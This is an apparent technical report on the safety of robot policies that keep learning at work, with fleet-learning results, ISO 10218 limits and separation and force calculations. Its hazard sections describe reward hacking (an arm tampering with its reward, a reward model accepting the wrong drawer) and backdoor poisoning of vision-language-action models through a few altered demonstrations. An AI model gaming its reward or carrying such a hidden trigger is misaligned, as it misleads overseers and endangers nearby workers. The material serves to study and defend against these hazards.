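| Folding T-shirts | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving the phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) | 83.3% |
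| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) | 75.0% |

With the largest fleets, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, and the policies outperformed the human operators on every task. With the smallest fleets, every policy got worse. The drop was two or three trials out of 120 for flowers and T-shirts, which could easily be chance, but 28 percentage points for phone packaging. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may collect too few kinds of success to match its failures.

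Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether four robots would match the larger fleets if they practised for longer. A customer with four robots should not expect the results of a fleet of 96, and the policy may get worse.

Small changes to the training can also leave the fleet with a worse policy than it started with. With 16 robots, the standard settings raised the success rate at phone packaging from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search for matching successes, so that the policy copied all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. When they sent new versions to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500, it fell to 75.0%. Operators who approve a learning process should therefore treat these settings as part of what they are approving.

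The robots received their movements from cloud servers, and the paper describes no rule that keeps one policy version in use for a whole attempt, so the version may change while a robot is halfway through packing a phone. However, the system attaches the version number to every set of movements it sends, so an investigator with those records could establish which policy was in control. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, a reply to its last request may still arrive, containing movements chosen for a scene that has since changed. The restarted program recognises and discards such replies.

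### Whether this counts as reinforcement learning

Collective Experience Learning counts as learning in the field, because the robots' own attempts change the policy while they do the task. It may not count as reinforcement learning, because it copies recorded movements without using a critic or estimating an action's advantage.

But the examples come from trial and outcome, and with a reward of 1 or 0 the two approaches are mathematically close. Let J be the chance that the policy succeeds, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase J is

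∇J = E[y × Σ ∇log π(a | o)] = J × E[Σ ∇log π(a | o) | success]

Failed attempts add nothing to the average because their y is 0. The average therefore points in the direction that makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, which is also the direction that copying them gives. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses this result to prove that a single, sufficiently small update improves the policy. The proof assumes that all the successes come from the current policy, but the real store also holds successes from earlier versions. The effect of many updates in a row has to be tested by experiment, and in experiments with small fleets they sometimes don't help.

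The same analysis supports using failures to decide what to train on. In a simplified task with independent stages, the benefit of copying a success from one stage grows with the square of that stage's failure rate. Copying a success from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps 16 times as much as copying one from a stage that fails 5% of the time.

A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its robots do not use reinforcement learning, even though their policy changes many times a day. A contract or site rule should cover any change to a policy in service, whatever method produced it.

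### A small learner on top of a large model

Developers can also leave the large model unchanged and train a much smaller network to adjust the robot's movements. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for the few seconds of a task that need the most precision, such as fitting a screwdriver onto a tiny screw.

An extra network first learns to compress the large model's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, called the RL token. A good token contains enough information for another network to reconstruct that representation. The large model and the token network are then frozen, and two small networks are trained while the robot practises. One, called the critic, rates movements. The other, called the actor, receives the token and the movement the large model proposes, and produces an edited movement. A penalty during training keeps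 the edits small unless the critic rates a different movement as clearly better. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

The networks are small enough to learn on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates per second. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a two-hour session in which a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster, using only 15 minutes of recorded practice. Resetting the scene and other overhead took up the rest. Xu and colleagues report that success rose from 20% to 65% on a harder task that involved inserting a screw.

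The robot became faster than the people who had taught it. A typical Ethernet insertion took the robot 66 control steps, compared with 146 for a person using remote control and 228 for the large model alone. At the large model's rate of 50 steps per second, these are about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.6 seconds. Half of the robot's trials were faster than any of the recorded demonstrations. Some of the gain may come from shorter pauses, but an assessor still cannot use the demonstrations to predict how fast the robot will eventually work.

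The RL token also lacks the strict zero in Wang and colleagues' rule. Its penalty discourages movements far from the large model's proposal, but a high enough rating from the critic can outweigh the penalty.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its own version of the method, with one robot and roughly 30 to 100 attempts per task. The average success rate rose from 81.0% to 85.0%. Phone charging improved from 60.0% to 75.8%, while flower arranging and stool assembly got slightly worse. This version differed from the original in several details, so the test is better evidence about how well the general idea transfers than about the published results.

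### Software that chooses what to practise

In all three systems, people choose the tasks, reset the scene and judge the results. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIND, a system in which a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) does much of this work.

After each attempt, FIND leaves the objects where they are, and the vision-language model identifies which tasks from a fixed list are now possible. If the cube is already in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. The system more often chooses tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. It calculates each task's success rate over its last 20 attempts and gives the task a weight of one minus that rate, with a small minimum. If the robot succeeds at one task 50% of the time and at another 90%, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so it practises the weaker task five times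 out of six. Because of the minimum weight, the robot still occasionally repeats tasks it has mastered, so the system can detect a regression.

The vision-language model then compares pictures taken before and after the attempt and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. This result is the reward used to train a small network that corrects the movements of a frozen vision-language-action model. A fixed setting limits the size of the corrections.

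Across eight tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people outside the training loop. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to step in 30 times to fix the scene, or once every 12 minutes on average, so the robot could not have run unattended.

If the vision-language model wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the training rewards the wrong movements, and the robot practises that task less often because its success rate looks higher than it is. The two pictures also don't show what happened between them, so an arm could hit the edge of the table, or somebody's hand, and still receive the full reward if the cube ended up in the bowl.

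### How far these trials are from customers' sites

These papers often use the word "deployment", but not necessarily to mean commercial service. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment for four hours and name no customer. In an accompanying web article, they describe learning from robots in homes, stores and factories as a future possibility. The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* worked at a single collection site, where operators watched over the robots' safety, and each training run lasted seven or eight hours. Fang and colleagues used one workspace. Physical Intelligence says only that its method "could even run directly during deployment".

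The trials show that a policy can improve within hours on real robots with real objects, but not how it behaves after months of updates or around people who are busy with their own work and don't expect the robot to change.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports any contact forces, near misses or injuries, so it is unclear whether any occurred. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety".

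The scoring rules in *Learning from Fleet Experience* come closest to a safety measure. A robot assembling the stool fails if it pokes the table, and a robot arranging flowers fails if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres. A developer could extend these rules to cover hard contact or movement close to a person, and apply them when labelling attempts for training. But if each attempt is labelled only as a success or a failure, a bruised hand counts the same as a badly closed box. And the policy could learn from a dangerous movement only after a robot had made it.

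## Finding the hazards that learning adds

An ordinary machine risk assessment lists the ways a machine can injure someone, estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, and sets out protective measures. For a packing arm, the list includes a hand crushed against the table, a blow from the gripper and a dropped bottle. Learning mainly changes how often these accidents happen and how hard the arm hits, and it adds few new kinds of injury. The changes can happen after the assessor has signed the assessment.

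An assessor can keep the ordinary list and add, for each injury, how training could make it more likely or worse and what someone on site would notice if it did. The estimates also need a different basis, because training can change how the robot moves. Even if the arm passed 60 cm from a worker's hands in every test, the assessor should assume that it can reach them unless something outside the policy prevents it.

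*Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) recommends combining ethics, system-level safety engineering and AI assurance in one safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for its use. For a learning robot, this would put the reward and the guarding in the same document, although different teams usually choose them.

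### A faster path past a worker's hands

Suppose a developer rewards the packing arm for finished boxes per hour. A worker stands beside the arm and refills its tray. The tested version swings wide of the worker. During training, the arm tries a more direct path, which saves ten seconds per box. It also drops fewer bottles because it carries them for less time. The figures below are invented.

| | Wide path | Direct path |
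|---|---|---|
| Time per box | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Success rate | 90% | 95% |
| Finished boxes per hour | 54 | 68 |
| Usual distance from the worker's hands | 60 cm | 10 cm |
| Contact with a hand | 1 in 100,000 boxes | 1 in 2,000 boxes |
| Average working time between contacts | 1,667 hours | 28 hours |

Success and throughput improve, but contacts become 60 times as frequent. The contacts may also become more severe. If the arm moves 20% faster, it carries 44% more kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

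The reward does little to discourage the direct path. It doesn't penalize near misses or contacts that leave the box intact. Even if every contact stopped the line for ten minutes, the direct path would save ten seconds per box and lose an average of only 0.3. To cancel the time saving alone, the penalty for each contact would have to equal about five and a half hours of lost work. Testing may not reveal the problem, since a test of 120 boxes has only a 6% chance of including a contact.

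The first countermeasure is to record the arm's speed and its distance from people separately from the reward. Enforcing a minimum separation distance outside the policy would rule out the direct path.

Rewards for real robots often do not take people into account. In *PAKT* (2026), robots learned assembly tasks such as inserting a computer memory module. The reward was 1 if an image classifier gave pictures from the wrist camera a score above 0.85, and 0 otherwise, so nothing outside those pictures affected the reward. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states more generally that conditions the reward does not measure remain unprotected.

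*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot that can pack also avoids the person beside it. The researchers trained two vision-language-action models to control a pair of real arms. Some demonstrations showed a person sharing the workspace, and others showed the robot doing its part of the job alone. In tasks where a person and the robot worked side by side, collisions were the most common failure specific to working with people. Policies trained on demonstrations with a person present collided substantially less. The researchers scored human safety separately from handling, so collisions showed up in the results even when the robot packed well.

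These policies learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show reinforcement learning moving an arm closer to someone. That part of the packing example relies on reasoning rather than direct evidence. It gets some support from *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where training for reward alone produced a safe policy on some control tasks and an unsafe one on others.

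### Rewards that accept the wrong result

A reward can also fail to match the job the robot is meant to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task, and gives the example of a robot that triggers a sensor without finishing its work. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm learned to tamper with its own reward by holding its tip in a region that represented a button. On a real site, reward hacking would show up as logged success that keeps improving while customers return more orders.

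Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a subtler case, in which real success rises too. A robot had to open the middle drawer, and a model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened a wrong drawer |
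|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer gave most failures low scores, but it scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. The effect on the policy roughly follows the exponential rule from Learning While Deploying, applied to whole attempts, so that training weights each attempt by exp(score/λ). In the simulated version, the starting policy succeeded in 17% of attempts, with an average score of 0.64, and opened the wrong drawer in 14%, with an average of 0.61. The remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned the average score for its type and λ were 0.5, the rule would raise successes to 30% and wrong drawers to 23%, and the other failures would become less common. The trained policies reached about 27% and 25%.

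A packing arm with this kind of reward might neatly pack more of the right products and more of the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. The current policy makes a few hundred attempts, a person labels the results, and the developer compares their scores. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure that scores above the average attempt is a warning. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

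*No Free Checker* (2026) suggests scoring each new version with several automatic checkers not used in its training. However, these checkers may share a blind spot. RoboReward-8B, a second reward model that Luo and colleagues tested, made the same mistake about the drawers. The safest first step is to log the actual results of the work separately from the reward and have people check a sample of boxes.

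### Unfamiliar movements near people

A robot using reinforcement learning finds better movements partly by trying ones it does not usually make. On site, the arm might approach the tray from unusual angles, overshoot, or brush against things it used to avoid.

*SLAC* (2025) counted how often a real two-armed mobile robot broke safety constraints while learning to wipe a whiteboard and clear rubbish from a table. Each method had 50 minutes of real practice on each of four tasks. A method that started from a policy trained in simulation broke the constraints 130 times in total, or about once every 90 seconds, compared with 45 times for a method that started from scratch.

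The researchers' own method broke them five times. Before any real practice, the robot learned a set of movements in simulation, with penalties for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. On the real robot, the learner could only choose among those movements. This method also learned the tasks better, succeeding in 33 of 40 final trials, compared with nine and none for the other two methods.

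None of the tasks included a person, and the counts are not a forecast for a packing arm. Small changes to a policy that is already competent, as in Learning While Deploying, should produce fewer wild movements, but Wang and colleagues published no counts to check this against.

The first countermeasure is to let the robot explore only while people are out of reach, and to run a frozen policy when they return. Software that makes exploration safer does not remove the need for this. *SafeExplorer* (2026) used a recovery controller to reduce falls during training in simulation, but the paper states that this does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

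### Skills that disappear

Training a robot on a new task changes the same parameters that produce its old skills. The robot may therefore fail at a job it hasn't done for several weeks, even though nobody deliberately changed how it does that job.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested on real robot arms whether a policy forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Separate policies for each of five single-arm tasks scored an average of 86.9 out of 100. A single policy trained on the five tasks in turn finished with an average of 31.4. It scored 85 on the last task, pushing a box, but 0 on hanging a cup, meaning it no longer even grasped the cup.

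Mixing old recordings into the training prevented the loss. When the researchers kept a fifth of the old data and used it for one training batch in five, the average was 97.2. Keeping only 2% of the old data still prevented most of the forgetting.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Zhu and colleagues reply that such results come from simulated tasks that resemble one another and may overlap with the models' original training data. But their own experiment used supervised training, and they cite simulation studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less. It is therefore uncertain how much a robot forgets when it learns by reinforcement on real, varied work.

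A model's general understanding of images may also get worse. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data alone reduced a model's score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and its score is weak evidence about whether it could still see a hand.

Later training could also damage a robot's ability to move away from a hand. Song and colleagues leave open whether their robots would still yield to people after learning a new task from demonstrations with nobody present. Developers should include recordings with people whenever they retrain a robot, and test for regressions on old tasks as well as new ones.

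### One update on every robot

A bad policy affects every robot that shares it, whereas a worn bearing on a conventional arm usually leaves the arm beside it working. One packing arm on the direct path would touch a hand about every 28 working hours, and a fleet of 96 would do so about every 17 minutes.

Evidence for this hazard comes from how the systems work, because none of the fleet trials described so far deliberately released a harmful update. In *Learning While Deploying*, each untested version typically reached the robots within a minute. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an isolated fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but these faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the software restarted individual robots while the others continued. The paper describes this protection for crashes and interruptions. A robot on the direct path has not crashed, so a restart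 would return it to the same path.

Staff might notice several robots making the same new mistake on the same day. If each incident report includes the policy version, someone can connect the incidents. The first countermeasure is to release an update to one robot, away from people, and keep the earlier version ready to restore.

### Data that the robot's own behaviour selects

A policy that learns from its own attempts also determines what data it will learn from next. Once the packing arm starts taking the direct path more often, it records fewer wide swings, so the next version has fewer examples of them to copy.

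Small differences can build up over many updates, even if no single update changes the arm's behavior much. Suppose each update copies only the latest successes, and the direct path succeeds 95% of the time and the wide one 90%. Each update then multiplies the odds that the arm takes the direct path by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the arm starts by using the direct path for 10% of boxes, it will use it for 62% after 50 updates and 96% after 100.

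*Learning from Fleet Experience* stores successes in a rolling window, so recordings of a path the robot no longer takes would eventually drop out. Human help can skew the data too. If operators always stop the arm before it reaches someone's hand, the learner rarely records what would have happened next. *No Free Checker* notes that automatic success checkers face a similar problem, because training a policy changes the data the checker later receives.

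The case for this hazard is mainly theoretical. The losses in that paper's smallest fleets may be an example, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Developers can keep a permanent store of older recordings in the training mix, as Wang and colleagues did. They should also compare how often each version uses each path, because that comparison reveals a gradual shift before anyone is hurt.

### Habits that co-workers rely on

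Suppose a packing arm has always paused before returning to the tray, and a worker has learned to reach in during the pause. Further training then removes the pause because it wastes time. The arm and the worker now reach for the tray at the same time, though both may be doing their jobs well. The first warning may come from workers who flinch or complain that the robot has become "jumpy".

The closest experiment used an online game rather than robots. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked paid participants to sort 150 objects with advice from a program. Halfway through, an update raised the program's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compared with teams whose program stayed the same, teams with the updated program did worse if it made new kinds of errors and better if it didn't.

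The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old packing arm waits for the worker in 80 of 100 test situations and the new one waits in 85, including 68 of the original 80. The new arm waits more often overall, but C is only 68/80, or 85%. In the other 12 situations, a worker who expects the arm to wait will now be wrong.

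The game's players could relearn the program's weaknesses by losing a few cents, but people working beside a robot could be injured while relearning how it behaves. Before an update, the site should ask workers which of the robot's habits they rely on, check whether the new version keeps those habits, and show the workers what has changed.

### Corrupted or malicious recordings

A few altered demonstrations can teach a robot a behaviour that appears only when it sees a particular cue. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested this on a real arm, with 200 ordinary demonstrations and two altered ones for each of four tasks. When the cue was present, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and carried out the attackers' chosen task in 46. Without the cue, it still failed in 32 of 80 trials, so some of the 72 failures would probably have happened anyway, and the 46 trials in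 which it did the attackers' task are clearer evidence that the attack worked.

A second group reported a similar result on another arm in *AttackVLA* (2025). The attackers' chosen behaviour appeared in 50% of trials on average, while the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks was 60%. Ordinary testing could miss such an attack completely, and there might be no sign of it on site until the cue appeared.

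Both experiments altered demonstrations used for imitation. Robots that learn at work may be more exposed to such tampering because their recordings and success labels come from many people and places, but this is an inference. Honest mistakes can also corrupt the data, for example when a tired operator marks damaged boxes as successes. Developers should restrict who can add or relabel recordings and store the source of each one, so that they can remove suspect data and retrain.

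### The hazards of leaving a policy alone

Developers can fairly reply that a frozen policy keeps repeating its dangerous failures. Suppose a worker has to reach in after every failed box. At 72 boxes an hour, and with the failure rates of the 96 phone-packaging robots, the worker would reach in about 15 times an hour before the learning and about once an hour afterwards.

In an early version of Song and colleagues' waste-sorting task, the people demonstrating the job stopped the robot's arms in place when someone approached. The policy trained on those recordings "frequently collided with the human", and would have kept doing so if the researchers had stopped training there. They told the demonstrators to pull the arms back instead, and the resulting policy learned to avoid people.

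The improvement came because people noticed the danger and changed the demonstrations. Learning from success and failure alone would help only where the danger also makes the task fail or someone marks it as a failure. In the packing example, the direct path reduces failed boxes from 6 an hour to 3.6, so the worker has fewer spills to clear, but the arm still touches a hand 60 times as often.

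## Setting limits that learning cannot change

In the packing example, the arm learned to move within 10 cm of a worker's hands because nothing outside the policy prevented it. Engineers can limit the policy with separate equipment that training cannot alter. The policy still proposes every movement, but the equipment slows or stops the arm when a movement exceeds a fixed limit.

### Policy, filter and safety functions

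In a packing cell built this way, the policy runs on an ordinary computer and proposes the arm's next movements. A safety filter, often on the same computer, can adjust them, for example by slowing the gripper as it nears a person. The arm's safety controller is separate from both. It measures the joints' actual speed and position, and stops the arm if either exceeds its limit. A laser scanner scans the floor and signals the safety controller directly when someone comes too close.

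A filter can steer the arm around a person's hand and let it keep working, but most filters for learned policies are research software, and nobody has shown that they fail rarely enough to protect a person on their own. Safety functions can usually only slow or stop the arm, but engineers design them to a stated failure rate. A bad update to the learned policy also doesn't change how the speed monitor works.

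Limits are protected from learning only if the training program cannot write to the safety controller. A developer who sends out new limits together with new policies makes it possible again for the learning process to change the limits, even if the safety controller and the policy run on different computers.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, including the gripper, the goods and the task program. Neither table of contents lists a clause on policies that learn, but the safety functions in both parts limit what the arm does, whatever software drives it.

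The trade magazine article Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required only a few. Several of the functions and capabilities in the standard bear directly on a policy that changes:

| Limit | What the standard provides | Learned change it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Monitoring of speed limits | The arm finds faster movements |
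| Workspace | Software-based and dynamic limits on motion | The arm starts reaching over a new part of the table |
| Stopping | Limits on stopping time and stopping distance | The arm carries loads further out and takes longer to stop |
| Distance to people | Speed and separation monitoring | The arm takes a shorter path past a worker |
| Contact | Power and force limiting | The arm hits harder when it touches someone |

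Dynamic limits can change while the robot is running, so the signal that changes them should come from safety equipment, such as a door switch. If the policy can send that signal, it may learn to open up more space because doing so earns more reward.

The standard also specifies how reliable these functions must be, as a performance level (PL) or a safety integrity level (SIL). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. Part 1 now requires PL d or SIL 2 for most robots. It accepts PL b or SIL 1 for Class I robots, which have moving parts weighing at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s.

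Part 2 assigns default levels to individual functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an emergency stop needs PL c, while a protective stop and the reduced-speed function need PL d. Reduced speed cannot exceed 250 mm/s. Designers may depart from these default levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's table of contents lists it as normative, which makes it binding.

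*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controller maker KEBA, lists the options for meeting the higher level. One is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one failure in about 2.3 million hours. One robot would have to run continuously for 258 years to accumulate that many hours, and a fleet of 96 would need 2.7 years. A developer who has watched a policy pack a few hundred cartons cannot claim a failure rate anywhere near that low for the policy itself.

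But the failure rate does not measure whether somebody chose the right limit. A speed monitor set to 1.0 m/s may work perfectly in a cell that is safe only up to 0.5 m/s. The standard therefore requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorised changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe its use of checksums, short codes calculated from the settings that change if a setting does. Checksums are convenient for learning robots because a policy update should change the policy's checksum but not the checksum of the safety settings. If both change, the safety settings have been altered too.

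The standard applies to industrial sites closed to the public. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its exclusions include household consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, so the limits on a laundry-folding robot in a home would need another justification.

### How much room a faster arm needs

Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between a person and a moving arm for the arm to stop before they meet. The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm:

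S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm, and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the arm then takes to brake. The factor of ½ applies because an arm that brakes at a constant rate covers half the distance it would have covered without braking. C allows for the part of a body that can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

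Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s stops in 0.3 seconds, but at 1.0 m/s, with the same brakes, it needs 0.6 seconds.

| | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and braking | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Arm moves during reaction | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.075 m | 0.30 m |
| Distance before fixed allowances | 0.77 m | 1.52 m |

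*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets the allowances at 8 cm for C and 2 cm for each of the two measurement errors, in a laboratory setup that tracked people's hands. Those values would bring the distances to 0.89 m and 1.64 m. A floor scanner could need a much larger C.

If a policy learns to move the arm twice as fast, the arm therefore needs about twice the room. Suppose the cell was laid out for an arm speed of 0.5 m/s, and the scanner triggers a stop when a person is 0.77 m away. If training has raised the arm's speed to 1.0 m/s and the arm and the person are heading straight for each other, they meet after about 0.31 seconds, with the arm still moving at 0.65 m/s. The scanner and the brakes have worked as designed, but the layout is no longer valid. A speed limit of 0.5 m/s in the safety controller would have kept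 the layout valid however many times the policy was updated.

Stopping time also depends on the load and on how far the arm reaches. For robots without built-in limits on stopping time or distance, the standard calls for stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. Anyone assessing a learning robot should use the worst combination of speed, load and extension that the safety settings permit, because the next policy version may operate the robot that way.

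The assumed human speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumed 0.8 m/s because the working area was small. At that speed, the slower arm in the table would need only 0.45 m before allowances. An assessor should ask why any assumed speed is well below walking speed.

The formula can also give the highest safe speed at a given distance. With the 12 cm of allowances, the arm can move at up to about 0.28 m/s when a worker is 60 cm away, and it must be stationary when the worker is 10 cm away. The direct path from the packing example would be impossible while the worker stood there. Even the original wide path would be slow, so a site that wants people this close may prefer to limit the force of contact instead.

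Many robot cells slow the arm gradually as someone approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the arm stops when someone enters an inner protective field and runs at its nominal speed when the surrounding warning field is clear. In between, the controller multiplies the nominal speed by a factor that rises steadily from 0 to 1.

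Learning can undermine this arrangement if the factor scales the policy's requested speed. Suppose the inner field ends at 0.60 m and the outer one at 1.64 m. A worker at 1.12 m is halfway between them, so an arm with a nominal speed of 1.0 m/s slows to 0.5 m/s, which requires 0.89 m of separation. If learning raises the requested speed to 1.5 m/s, the same factor lets the arm move at 0.75 m/s, which requires 1.24 m. The worker is now too close, even though the scanner settings have not changed. The safety controller should enforce a maximum speed in metres per second at each distance, not just a percentage.

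### When the arm may touch people

Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard it can be. Part 2 includes limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, in an annex that ISO marks as informative. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators must now measure both force and pressure during contact tests.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on contact energy becomes a limit on speed. If the struck body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the highest speed is

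v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h).

F_max is the highest permitted force, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With invented values of 200 newtons for F_max, 50,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, 6 kg for the arm and 3 kg for the body part, the reduced mass μ is 2 kg and the speed limit is 0.63 m/s. If the policy learns to lift several bottles at once, and this doubles the arm's effective mass, the speed limit falls to 0.58 m/s. The site therefore has to restrict the load as well as the speed, or set the speed limit for the heaviest load the arm can lift.

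The formula applies to a body part that is free to move away. The standard separately covers trapped body parts, such as a hand caught between the gripper and the table. A sharp corner can also exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. A robot that learns to carry boxes corner first could therefore exceed that limit without moving any faster.

### Limits inside the training objective

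Developers can also train the policy to respect a limit, using constrained reinforcement learning. Alongside the reward r_t, the training program counts a cost c_t, such as 1 for each contact with a person, and it searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π), subject to

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where d is the highest acceptable average cost per attempt. A common method puts a price κ on the cost and trains the policy to maximise J(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d), where J_C(π) is the average cost. The training program raises κ when the robot's recent cost exceeds d and lowers it when there is room to spare.

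The weakness is that E stands for an average. In the packing example, the wide path touches a hand once in 100,000 boxes and the direct path once in 2,000. Suppose the developer sets the limit at one contact in 10,000 boxes. The direct path is faster and succeeds more often, so the best policy under this rule uses it for as many boxes as the average permits. If p is that share, then

p/2,000 + (1 − p)/100,000 = 1/10,000,

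which gives p = 18%. The policy satisfies the constraint exactly and still sends the arm past the worker's hands on nearly one box in five. One arm would touch a hand about every 160 working hours, and a fleet of 96 would do so about every 1.7 hours.

A limit of zero would rule this out in the formula, but a training program estimates the average from recorded attempts, and a policy that will eventually cause a contact may handle thousands of boxes without one. The penalty weight κ also tends to rise only after contacts have occurred, and when real robots are learning, those are contacts with real people. Measuring something more frequent, such as time spent within 20 cm of a person, gives the program more to learn from, but the limit still restricts only the average.

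Constrained training is useful as an inner layer because a policy that has learned to keep its distance triggers fewer stops, which reduces lost production. But it cannot replace the outer limits. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *VLPSA* that when safety is trained into a policy, the resulting behaviour depends on how well the policy learned and has no separate geometric guarantee in situations the policy has not met.

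### Control barrier functions

A safety filter checks every movement as the robot works, so it can act on the single box that an average would overlook. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the robot comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all.

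Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 cm from a fixed post. If D is its distance from the post in metres, then h = D − 0.10. When the gripper approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. Let α be 2 per second, and suppose the policy keeps proposing 0.5 m/s. At 50 cm from the post, h is 0.40 and the limit is 0.8 m/s, so the filter changes nothing. At 30 cm the limit is 0.4 m/s, so the filter slows the gripper slightly. At 15 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 10 cm it is zero.

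A real arm can move in many directions, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_policy‖²

while keeping the barrier condition for every guarded part of the arm. The result is the smallest change to the policy's proposal that satisfies the limits.

α has to suit the arm's brakes, so raising it to reduce delays changes a safety setting. An arm that follows v = αh exactly must slow down at a rate of αv. At 0.8 m/s with α = 2, that is 1.6 m/s², just within the 1.67 m/s² that the arm in the earlier table can manage. With α = 10, it would be 8 m/s², and the arm would overshoot even though it would stop in time according to the filter's equations.

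People are harder to protect than posts because they move. If a person approaches at speed w, the condition becomes v ≤ αh − w. With h = 0.40, α = 2 and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the highest permitted speed is −0.8 m/s, so the arm must already be moving away from the person.

### What filters have achieved on robots

Only a few experiments on real hardware report how often a filtered arm still broke its limits. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put a filter between a frozen vision-language-action model and a small SO-101 arm. The arm had to place objects on a table while a person moved a bottle or a box across its path. The filter surrounded the gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids and was meant to keep them away from another ellipsoid around the obstacle.

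| 16 attempts each | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the obstacle | 11 | 3 |
| Arm completed the task | 13 | 11 |

The drop from 11 contacts to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of two completed tasks could easily be. The arm still touched the obstacle in nearly a fifth of the filtered attempts, which might be acceptable if the obstacle were a bottle but not if it were someone's hand.

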